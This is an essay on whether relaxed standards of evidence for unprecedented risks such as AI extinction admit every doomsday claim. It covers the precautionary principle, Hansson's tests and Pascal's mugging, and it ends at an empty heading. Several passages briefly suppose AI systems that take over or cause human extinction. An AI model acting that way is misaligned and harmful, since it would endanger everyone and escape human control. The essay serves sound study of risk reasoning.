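# The floodgates objection: must lower standards of evidence for unprecedented risks admit every doomsday claim?

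## The objection and the argument it answers

The floodgates objection concerns warnings of catastrophes that have never happened. People ordinarily judge a forecast partly by whether similar forecasts have come true. Some people who give such warnings, including those who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, ask for an exemption from this test. They say that the failure of all past extinction warnings shouldn't count against a new one, because if any had come true, nobody would be alive to observe it. Critics reply that anyone predicting any other apocalypse can claim the same exemption, so whoever grants it to AI researchers must also grant it to street preachers who say the world is ending, and take both seriously.

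The name comes from the law, where judges have long worried that allowing one new kind of lawsuit would "open the floodgates" to more suits than the courts could hear. A judge can worry about this volume while still thinking the case at hand is a good one. People who apply the objection to doomsday claims usually also worry that nobody could tell the good claims from the bad.

### Track records and one-shot risks

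A track-record test judges a warning by whether earlier forecasts of the same kind, or by the same people, have come true. Insurers use the first method when they estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Forecasting competitions use the second, scoring each entrant's stated probabilities against what happened. Both methods work well for car accidents and elections.

A one-shot risk is a possible catastrophe that has never happened and would leave no second chance to learn from it. Anyone who can check the record of extinction forecasts will find that none has come true, because nobody would be left to check after one did. This holds whether all such warnings are foolish or the next one is correct, so the record is not evidence for either possibility.

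Testing the forecasters instead of the forecasts is of limited help, because a forecaster can score well overall while greatly overstating rare risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) show this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and there only slightly. F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01² under the logarithmic rule (which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and 0.01³ under the Brier score (which uses squared errors). Chance variation in the scores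 is far larger, so detecting F's advantage takes roughly 1/0.01⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a hundred million, and 1/0.01⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion. Nobody has a record that long, so someone with a superb record on elections could be exaggerating the risk of extinction enormously without this being detectable from their scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore extinction forecasts about AI. They agree with the forecasters that track records cannot settle the matter, but disagree about what follows from that.

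The exemption, though, covers only the fact that the world has not ended before. A forecast that named a date still counts as a failure once the date has passed, because a correct one would have come true. A newspaper essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker carries a picture of placards announcing the end of the world in 1934, 1964, 2011 and 2017, and every one of those forecasts failed a fair test.

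The same disagreement appears in debates about AI that never mention forecasting. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that the catastrophic risks are manageable, applied a track-record test to technologies, relying on the premise that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible, relied on the premise that existential risks allow no second chance. The two agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found that one source of their disagreement was whether people could recover from the failures.

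### The objection as a reductio

Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay with the exemption and the objection back to back. They grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be of use, and then remark that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. Spelled out, the reasoning behind that kind of remark is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it:

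1. A warning of a one-shot risk is exempt from track-record tests.
2. Every claim that the world is about to end concerns a one-shot risk.
3. No other test separates the end-of-the-world claims that deserve attention from those that do not.
4. Therefore we must take every end-of-the-world claim seriously.

Hardly anyone will accept line 4, so the critic concludes that line 1 must be rejected. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct other popular objections this way, writing out premises that critics mostly leave unstated and attributing the full argument to no one in particular. The argument here should not be attributed to any one critic either. The critics quoted below hold parts of it, and some would reject line 3.

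Line 2 is close to true by definition, and the people who issue the warnings will not give up line 1. The argument therefore depends mostly on line 3. That line would be false if there were a filter, meaning any test, other than a track record, that sorts these claims.

Line 4 also doesn't follow from line 3. If nobody can sort the claims, one could just as well dismiss them all as admit them all. The argument needs another premise, presumably that a claim nobody has ruled out deserves a hearing when the threatened loss is large enough. The size of the stakes enters the argument through this premise, which is one reason why people who raise the objection are often making different complaints.

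### Three versions

On the logical version, only a track record can separate credible claims from the rest. In the best-known illustration, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. They say nobody would take this seriously and people would ask for evidence. In a companion case, someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record should not persuade anyone either, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

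The example is effective against anyone who offers a bare number and expects deference, but it undermines line 3. Asking for evidence is enough to reject the alien forecast, without considering track records. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they complain that the AI forecasts fail the same test, and they name a one-shot risk that passes it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts large enough to end civilisation, which nobody has ever observed. This case refutes line 3 as a universal claim. It leaves a more modest claim that is harder to answer, which is that no filter works for dangers that depend on future technology and human choices, where there is no physical model to extrapolate from.

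Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the complaint more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023 on the site of his firm, a16z. He asked the people who warn of extinction for a testable hypothesis, for an account of what would falsify it, and for some way of knowing "when we are getting into a danger zone". Their only answer, he wrote, was "You can't prove it won't happen!" If that really were the only answer he would be right to dismiss it, since it serves equally well for aliens. (He has since become an adviser to the US president on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, so the complaint has a hearing in government.)

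But Andreessen's questions are themselves tests that a claim about AI could pass or fail, and a claimant could answer the one about the danger zone before any catastrophe happened. Elsewhere in the essay, he likens concern about AI to millenarian apocalypse cults and to the panics that he says greeted electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. Here he groups the warning about AI with failed warnings and infers that it is wrong too, which is the inference that the exemption was meant to block. He also concedes that new technologies have often led to bad outcomes and that a moral panic does not show there is nothing to worry about.

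The Pascalian version of the objection is that filters exist but don't help. Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter persuades everyone to lower the probability they assign to a claim from one in a thousand to one in a billion. If the claimant then multiplies the threatened loss by a million, the expected loss is back where it was. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see this happening when people count all the lives that might ever have been lived among the losses from extinction, which makes preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational, because the stakes are eternal. Philosophers call a closely related problem Pascal's mugging, in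 which an extremely improbable claim dominates a decision because the claimed stakes are so large.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, answers this charge in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing harm on the scale of extinction, and he says this is too high for the argument to be a Pascal's wager. The argument also doesn't need infinite losses, since many finite outcomes on the way to very advanced AI would be unacceptable too. It therefore rests on a sizeable probability of a large finite loss, which decision theory routinely deals with.

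Bengio's reply works for AI if the 5% figure is worth anything, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it is and want policymakers to ignore surveys of that sort. The reply does not fully answer the Pascalian version, because Bengio argues only that the probability of the AI risk is not tiny. He does not explain what to do about a claim with a probability of one in a billion whose promoter asserts a loss a billion times greater.

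The practical version is closest to the legal original. Even if filters work and high stakes do not override them, too many claims would still get through for anyone to act on. Pinker (2018) made this case in *Enlightenment Now*, some years before the present argument over AI. In an essay he adapted from the book, he writes that the list of menaces has ballooned to include nanobots, robots that enslave us, AI that turns people into raw materials, and teenagers brewing a genocidal virus. He argues that humanity has a limited budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that exotic scenarios use up what is needed for climate change and nuclear war. He adds that people judge probability by how easily they can picture something, so they give a science-fiction plot as much weight as a real hazard.

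False alarms also do harm, and Pinker gives good examples. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for a final proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. That is the exemption almost word for word, and he used it to support a claim that turned out to be false. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars fixing the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year rolled over to 2000. Countries that had made no preparations also came through without trouble. Pinker expects fears of annihilation by AI to prove unfounded too.

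Y2K is persuasive because the unprepared countries show what would have happened without the repairs. A one-shot risk to the whole species offers no such comparison. Pinker also applies the record of failed predictions inconsistently. In the same book, he counts forty years of failed expert predictions against forecasts of nuclear terrorism, yet he treats nuclear war as an unmistakable threat, although no forecast of a civilisation-ending nuclear war has come true. He must be using another criterion, and it appears in another extract from the book, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. There he separates AI takeover from the "real challenges" because he thinks the mechanism fails: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and engineers test systems before handing over control. Whether or not he is right about AI, checking the mechanism is a way to filter doomsday claims.

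A related objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, and point out that more money could serve both present and future problems. Bengio similarly notes that people do not usually ask others to stop discussing climate change for the sake of the debate on child labour. Neither reply fully answers Pinker's worry, which grows with the number of risks on the list, because a budget is harder to divide among two hundred causes than between two.

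### Lower standards and degrees of seriousness

Much of the objection's force comes from treating a lower standard of evidence as if it were no standard. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet civil courts still reject plenty of claims. Bengio would require less evidence to take a danger seriously than to dismiss it, so given the stakes, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Taken alone, that demand would admit every doomsday claim, because nobody has very strong evidence against them all. But he applies it only where a compelling basic case for the danger already exists, so that condition determines which claims are admitted. Everyone who predicts doom finds their own case compelling, so Bengio needs some way of telling which cases are, and critics are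 right to ask him for it.

"Take seriously" is just as ambiguous. It can mean investigating a claim, which takes some researchers' time. It can mean preparing for the danger by building defences or making fallback plans. Or it can mean forbidding or slowing the supposedly dangerous activity, which harms everyone who would have gained from it. Line 4 of the reductio sounds absurd because readers take it in this last sense, and no society could ban everything that some prophet has linked to the end of the world. If it means "investigate, at least briefly", following it would only be a nuisance, because most doomsday claims would take very little time to investigate.

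The people in this dispute agree more about the less demanding measures than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, but they want governments to respond faster to new evidence and adopt policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Bengio wants heavy investment in understanding and reducing the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept. He also wants regulation and treaties, and would accept slower progress towards a cure for cancer if that bought time to control the danger. Such a delay would impose a large and certain sacrifice on people who may doubt the danger altogether, and justifying it requires far better evidence than justifying research funds does.

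## Arguments from bare possibility and two tests that limit them

The weakest argument for a doomsday claim is that nobody has ruled it out. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls this a mere-possibility argument, meaning one that rests only on the fact that an action could lead to some outcome. If such arguments were good enough, the floodgates objection would succeed, because people can make up as many of them as they like.

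People can construct an unlimited number of arguments from bare possibility because nobody can trace all the effects of an action. Almost anything a government does could start a social conflict that grows into a war. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), takes another example from Michael King and colleagues, in which a chemical made in a laboratory sets off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life on Earth. One could tell the same story about the oceans instead of the ozone layer. Nobody can rule out such a reaction for every chemical not yet made. A ban on making new chemicals would remove the danger, but it would also end the development of new medicines.

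The public hears about only a few of these possibilities, and the selection is biased. Hansson warns that when only one side of a dispute has rich or passionate supporters, people can get the false impression that all the possibilities support the same conclusion.

### A principle that forbids its own remedy

Philosophers and lawyers had worked on this problem before the current dispute over AI, because it affects the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before scientists have established that the harm will occur. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has three parts, which *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out. The damage condition specifies what sort of harm counts. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the causal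 link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what they must do when both conditions hold, which can range from funding research to a complete ban.

A well-known version of the precautionary principle, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, covers any harm to human health or the environment. Its knowledge condition is weak because it requires a threat but does not require cause and effect to be fully established scientifically. The remedy is "precautionary measures", which the statement does not specify.

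Manson's "catastrophe principle" is the version of the precautionary principle that requires us to apply the remedy if an activity could, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. The floodgates objection tacitly relies on something close to this principle.

Manson's criticism adapts an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in the Christian God as a precaution against eternal punishment. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible too. Turner and Hartzell describe one who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes anyone who believes as a precaution. If that god exists, Pascal's precaution brings about the loss it was meant to prevent.

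A remedy for an earthly catastrophe can go wrong in the same way. Greenhouse gas emissions could make the planet uninhabitable, so the catastrophe principle requires drastic cuts. But drastic cuts could cause a worldwide depression, the depression could lead to a nuclear war, and the war could end civilisation. So the principle also forbids the cuts. The second chain of events is flimsy, but someone who accepts the catastrophe principle has agreed that possibility is enough, so they cannot reject the chain for being flimsy.

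*Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's article, considers repairing the principle by applying it only when the remedy will not cause a catastrophe of its own. This doesn't help, because nobody can rule out such a catastrophe for any remedy.

Manson's result damages the catastrophe principle more than the floodgates objection does. It shows that heeding every doomsday claim would be impossible, because some of the precautions would be incompatible with others, whereas the floodgates objection is that it would be absurd or ruinously expensive. This doesn't refute the people who warn of one-shot risks, since they can claim an exemption from track-record tests without treating bare possibility as enough to justify precautions.

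The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar charge in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) against rules closer to those governments adopt. He targets a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He includes a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility to avoid "palpable absurdity". He argues that the rule is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

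Some of his examples are familiar trade-offs. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which adds to global warming. An agency that demands long trials for new drugs protects patients from harmful ones but also delays treatments they need. A less familiar example is arsenic in American drinking water. When the government was considering cutting the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and lead people to dig their own wells, in places where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more.

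There is much stronger evidence for these side effects than for a depression that leads to nuclear war, so a slightly stricter knowledge condition would not exclude them. But a regulator who has evidence about both dangers can compare them by estimating how many people each is likely to kill. The paralysis comes from a rule under which any risk above a low threshold is decisive, whatever the risk on the other side.

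Defenders of precaution say that hardly anyone proposes a rule that any risk can trigger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because his argument assumes such a rule and also assumes that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in the historical cases that defenders cite, the harms on the two sides were usually unequal. Marko Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, notes that the usual definitions contain no contradiction, and that one arises only when someone applies the principle to the precautions it recommends. He concludes that the criticism defeats only implausible interpretations.

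These replies succeed as a defence of the precautionary principle, but they mean that mere possibility is no longer a sufficient reason for action. Another knowledge condition has to replace it, and Turner and Hartzell explain why setting one is difficult. A condition that is too weak is open to Manson's objection, but one that is too strong excludes the scientifically uncertain cases for which people wanted the principle. Later versions that require "realistic" or plausible threats need a condition between the two.

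Steve Clarke, another philosopher, applied the argument in 2005 to calls for halting or restricting research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions of the principle that seem strong enough to justify significant restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but do not seem strong enough to justify restrictions. A ban on AI, for example, might prevent the creation of a machine that would have destroyed humanity or of one that would have saved it.

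Clarke's dilemma is convincing if versions differ only in how little evidence they require. It doesn't rule out restricting a technology on the grounds that the case against developing it is better than the case against leaving it undeveloped. That would require a way to compare the two cases even when nobody can put a probability on either.

### Hansson's two tests

Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared that tiny machines would control people's minds or replace the human race, and enthusiasts hoped that they would cure cancer. Nobody knew whether anyone could build such machines, so any probability would have been meaningless. He therefore looked for a way to assess the arguments by their structure. The negative version of a mere-possibility argument runs:

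1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, A should not happen.

In one of Hansson's examples, A is the development of nanotechnology and B is a new means of mind control. In the positive version, B is something good, such as a device that clears blocked arteries, and the conclusion is that A should go ahead. Hansson notes that each camp was fully aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

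He does not think all such arguments are bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop, because the pistol could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but it would be reasonable to heed the warning.

The warning is a good one because so little counts against it. Pulling the trigger would achieve nothing beyond a moment's amusement, and putting the pistol down creates no danger. But the example is perhaps not as pure a case of bare possibility as Hansson makes it, because everyone knows what a loaded pistol does and that people sometimes wrongly believe a gun is empty. A warning that the pistol could set off an earthquake would have the same logical form but be much weaker.

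Hansson contrasts the pistol with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they could turn out to be toxic after many years of use. This is much less persuasive, since the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. He turns this kind of reply into a general procedure, the test of alternative effects. Someone who applies it looks for another possible effect of the same action, B′, that meets two conditions:

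- B′ is no less plausible than B, if A happens.
- Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.

If there is such an effect, it defeats the original argument. A brain implant that could control someone's behaviour could also let a disabled person move again. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out military attacks, but they could also gather intelligence, and rival states that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. A critic could answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and a supporter could reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute unresolved. He values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions, such as the supporter's belief that better intelligence prevents wars and the critic's belief that better weapons make wars more likely or more destructive.

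The test of alternative causes asks whether the action makes any difference. It defeats the argument if there is an outcome B′, which may be B itself, that meets two conditions:

- B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A.
- Preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.

Some people opposed nanotechnology because it could create a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and that any useful new technology, including one funded in place of nanotechnology, would probably create another. He applies the same test to supporters' claim that nanotechnology could provide a cheap way to desalinate seawater. Nobody knew what the solution would look like, so it might equally come from biotechnology. The prospect was perhaps a reason to fund science in general, but not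 nanotechnology in particular.

Neither test requires anyone to estimate a probability. One possibility is "no less plausible" than another if there is good reason to think so, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. But if there is evidence that B is more plausible than B′, the counterargument fails, so the tests cannot be used to dismiss evidence. Hansson admits in a note that a successful counterargument only cancels the argument against A. It does not show that A should go ahead, although his schemas suggest it does.

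Both kinds of counterargument can be used alongside evidence to answer the fear that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Studies have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated children than among others, and nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. This does not prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a case. But Hansson points out that, in the same sense, skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream could cause autism, or the vaccine could protect against it. A parent who refuses the vaccine because it could possibly cause autism has no more reason to worry about that possibility than about the others.

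### One claim about AI and one about aliens

One argument holds that nobody should build AI systems more capable than people, because they could cause human extinction. The possibility that such systems could cure cancer does not defeat this argument, because preventing extinction is more urgent than curing any disease. A critic who applies the test of alternative effects needs a benefit on the same scale. One such benefit is that the systems could also prevent extinction, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If both sides offer only possibilities, the argument fails the test.

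To revive the warning, its proponents have to explain why AI is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it. They might say that there are other ways to stop a pandemic, and that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. They might add that waiting would only postpone most of the benefits, while extinction would be permanent. Critics can dispute all of this, but the argument would then be about biology, engineering and the consequences of delay, and the warning would no longer rest on mere possibility.

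Whether the argument passes the test of alternative causes depends on who is asked to stop building AI. A single company can reply that its rivals would soon build the same system, so extinction would be no less plausible without its own work. This reply doesn't work against a demand that everyone stop, because if everyone stopped, no rival would build the system. The critic can still point to the pandemic that AI would have prevented, but this is the earlier objection and has the same answer.

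Suppose somebody warns that launching another weather satellite could provoke hidden aliens into destroying the Earth. The launch could just as well impress the aliens into protecting the Earth from an asteroid, so the argument fails the test of alternative effects. The aliens could also take offence if the launch did not happen, so the argument fails the test of alternative causes too. If the person giving the warning adds a detail, such as that the aliens regard satellites as an insult, an opponent can just as easily say that they regard satellites as a compliment.

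The critics are right that nobody should act on the warning about AI or the story about the aliens if it rests only on bare possibility. But when asked why the danger is more plausible than its opposite, people who warn about AI can give reasons that a critic has to answer, whereas the story about the aliens is no more plausible than its reverse. The tests therefore rule out some doomsday claims, but they are a modest filter.

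### What remains after the tests

Hansson suggests judging which of the remaining arguments are serious by criteria he proposed in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996) for decisions whose consequences are largely unknown. They include novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems. An engineered microbe that could spread in the wild would meet all three, while a new postage stamp design would meet none. AI systems more capable than people would be new and could spread through computer networks to every country. They would probably also disturb economies and governments, although whether those are in balance is debatable.

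An action can meet these criteria and still be safe. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, biologists voluntarily put off some of this work because they feared what it might release. At a conference in February 1975 they agreed that they could manage the dangers, and they resumed the experiments with safeguards. According to Hansson, massive evidence has since confirmed that they were right to resume. The criteria would have supported the pause, because the work was new and organisms that escaped might have multiplied without limit and upset ecosystems. But the criteria could not have determined when to end it, because that depended on what the biologists learned about the organisms.

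Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, later made the tests part of a longer procedure. It begins with a search for mere-possibility arguments that point in different directions. Scientists then evaluate these arguments and may refute some or make them more specific. The two tests and the three criteria come next. In the last step, which he calls hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers look for a course of action they could defend in retrospect.

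Even this procedure does not measure how much more likely one surviving danger is than another. Suppose that an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover both pass the two tests and meet all three criteria. The tests remove arguments that apply equally well to any option, but a government with money to prevent only one of these dangers could not use the tests to choose between them. Much of Pinker's worry about limited attention therefore remains, since a list of specific dangers can also be too long.

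Applying the tests also requires judgements of plausibility that the tests do not supply. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that would grow by converting ordinary water until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed everything. Hansson sees no obvious reason to single out this story among all the chemical doomsdays one could invent, such as the chain reaction in the ozone layer. Someone who believed the letter could have pointed to polywater's alleged ability to convert ordinary water. Whether the warning passed the test of alternative causes depended on whether that was a good reason, because without one, other chemical research was just as likely to end the world. The alleged ability was highly implausible to begin with, and chemists soon showed that polywater did not exist.

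## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Hansson's tests compare how plausible two outcomes are, so they don't help against someone who admits that a disaster is extremely improbable but says it would be so bad that the low probability hardly matters. People usually settle such trade-offs by expected loss, which gives strange answers when the losses are large enough.

A 5% chance that all 8 billion people now alive will die gives an expected loss of 400 million lives. A chance of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, of losing 10³⁰ lives gives an expected loss of ten billion. By this measure the remote danger is 25 times as serious as the 5% danger, yet almost everyone would deal with the 5% danger first, and with good reason. People can argue from evidence about whether 5% should be 2%, and that change would reduce the expected loss by less than a factor of three.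 But nobody can tell a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁵, a difference that reduces the expected loss from ten billion lives to a hundred thousand.

### The mugger's offer

The problem got its name from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our supposedly simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

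The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected loss can still be enormous. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

Yudkowsky's target was a formal version of Occam's razor, on which credence in a hypothesis halves with each extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less credible. In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he explains how this rule could deal with a stranger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. If a full description of the stranger's powers takes more than 332 bits, as it plausibly does, credence falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the expected benefit is less than one life. But an offer to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol) takes hardly any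 more bits to describe, and offsetting that many lives would take more than three googol bits. A person would dismiss the offer, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate in this way would let such remote possibilities override everything else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue without such exotic numbers. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for several times its value tomorrow. Pascal sees perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man would return ten times the money, and a much smaller chance that he would return two thousand times as much. The mugger then says that he has magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values the contents of the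 wallet at one happy day, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, and he hands over the wallet.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is to name one probability for every promise before he has heard the promise. While they were talking about money, he lowered his credence as the sums grew. How fast it has to fall is a matter of arithmetic. If a threat concerns N lives, the expected loss is N multiplied by the credence in a threat of that size:

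| Lives threatened (N) | Expected loss if credence is 1/√N | Expected loss if credence is 1/N | Expected loss if credence is 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1,000 lives | 1 life | A millionth of a life |
| One trillion | 1 million lives | 1 life | A trillionth of a life |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ lives | 1 life | 10⁻³⁰ of a life |

If credence falls more slowly than 1/N, the mugger can make the expected loss as large as he likes by naming a larger number. If it falls in proportion to 1/N, the expected loss from any one threat is the same whatever number he names. Yudkowsky points out that even then, adding up infinitely many possible threats, each with an expected loss of one life, gives an infinite total.

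Anyone making a doomsday claim can easily multiply the claimed loss by ten, and it's hard to see why doing so should make them at least ten times less credible. That is why the Pascalian version of the floodgates objection is serious.

One reply is that the stranger might just as well kill the people if he does get the money, so the two possibilities cancel out, as in the many-gods objection. In the comments under Yudkowsky's original post, one reader remarked that typing QWERTYUIOP could, for all anyone knows, cause nearly infinite suffering in some outside world, and typed it anyway. Another answered that the stranger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even the slightest imbalance decides the matter, and Yudkowsky thinks the possibilities would never balance exactly. Hansson's test of alternative effects has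 the same weakness, because it lets people treat two outcomes as equally plausible when nobody can tell which is more so. That is sensible for ordinary losses, but for someone who multiplies probabilities by 3↑↑↑↑3, a difference in the thirtieth decimal place outweighs every ordinary concern.

### Making great influence improbable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why credence should fall as fast as 1/N. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only a few of those N people can be deciders. Someone who knows nothing about their own position should therefore put their chance of being a decider on the order of 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. When he multiplies it by the number of lives, N cancels out, so the importance of the stranger's threat depends only on the strength of the evidence for it.

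Assigning a tiny prior probability to a claim causes trouble when the evidence for it is good. In Yudkowsky's story, a man refuses to give a stranger five dollars, and the stranger responds by tearing open the sky. The man still refuses, because he began with a probability of one in a googolplex that the stranger was honest. To change his mind, he would need evidence that is a googolplex times likelier if the stranger is honest than if he isn't. No human brain could take in that much evidence, and the chance that his neurons had rearranged themselves to fake it would always be greater than the chance that the stranger was honest. A few days later, a colleague shows him some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, so the same reasoning forces him to reject the equations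 too. This is a bad way to do physics, because the number of people a theory would allow us to help has no obvious bearing on whether it is true.

Yudkowsky had realized that the penalty need not make anyone quite so stubborn in practice. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger's story is true than if it is false, the credence rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and the expected benefit of paying rises from one life to a billion. So the man should pay, even though he remains almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever. He wrote that if he saw such a thing, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong and rethink it. He could not state a precise rule for doing so, and he called the problem wide open.

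The penalty is much smaller for dangers to the universe we can see. Yudkowsky's very rough estimate is that 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life are at stake and that a hundred billion humans have lived so far. The chance of being one of the few on whom so much depends is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. It would take 226 bits of evidence to overcome those odds, and anyone who looks around a room on Earth gets far more than that. (This assumes that things are as they appear. If future civilisations run many simulations of our time, most people with experiences like ours have less influence than they think.) A leverage penalty can therefore give us a reason to reject the mugger's claim without giving us one to dismiss the risk of human extinction.

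However, the penalty only stops people from strengthening a doomsday claim by inflating the stakes. It doesn't apply to a preacher who says that everyone will die on Tuesday and that nothing can prevent it, because he claims no influence over the outcome, though he also gives his listeners nothing to do. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), defends such priors as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger. Its author concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking under them.

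### Putting a ceiling on value

Someone who doesn't want to adjust the probabilities can instead adopt what economists call a bounded utility function, which limits how much value gains and losses can have. Each additional life or happy day adds less value than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling.

Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet if nothing could be worth more to him than 10¹⁶ happy days. That cap, about 27 trillion years, seems generous for one person but less so for a government that counts everyone's welfare. Eight billion people who live for 80 years each have about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ days between them, so the cap equals only about 43 such populations. The destruction of a thousand populations could then count as no worse than the destruction of 43. If Pascal found the mugger more credible, the cap would have to be even lower for him to keep his wallet.

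Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical about a limit on how bad things can get. They note that additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. They also object that a ceiling on how good things can get makes present choices depend on distant events. If wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe might already be close to the ceiling, and improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have almost no value. A limit on how bad things can get would have a similar effect, since one more massacre would hardly matter in a universe with a terrible enough past.

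### Accepting the gamble

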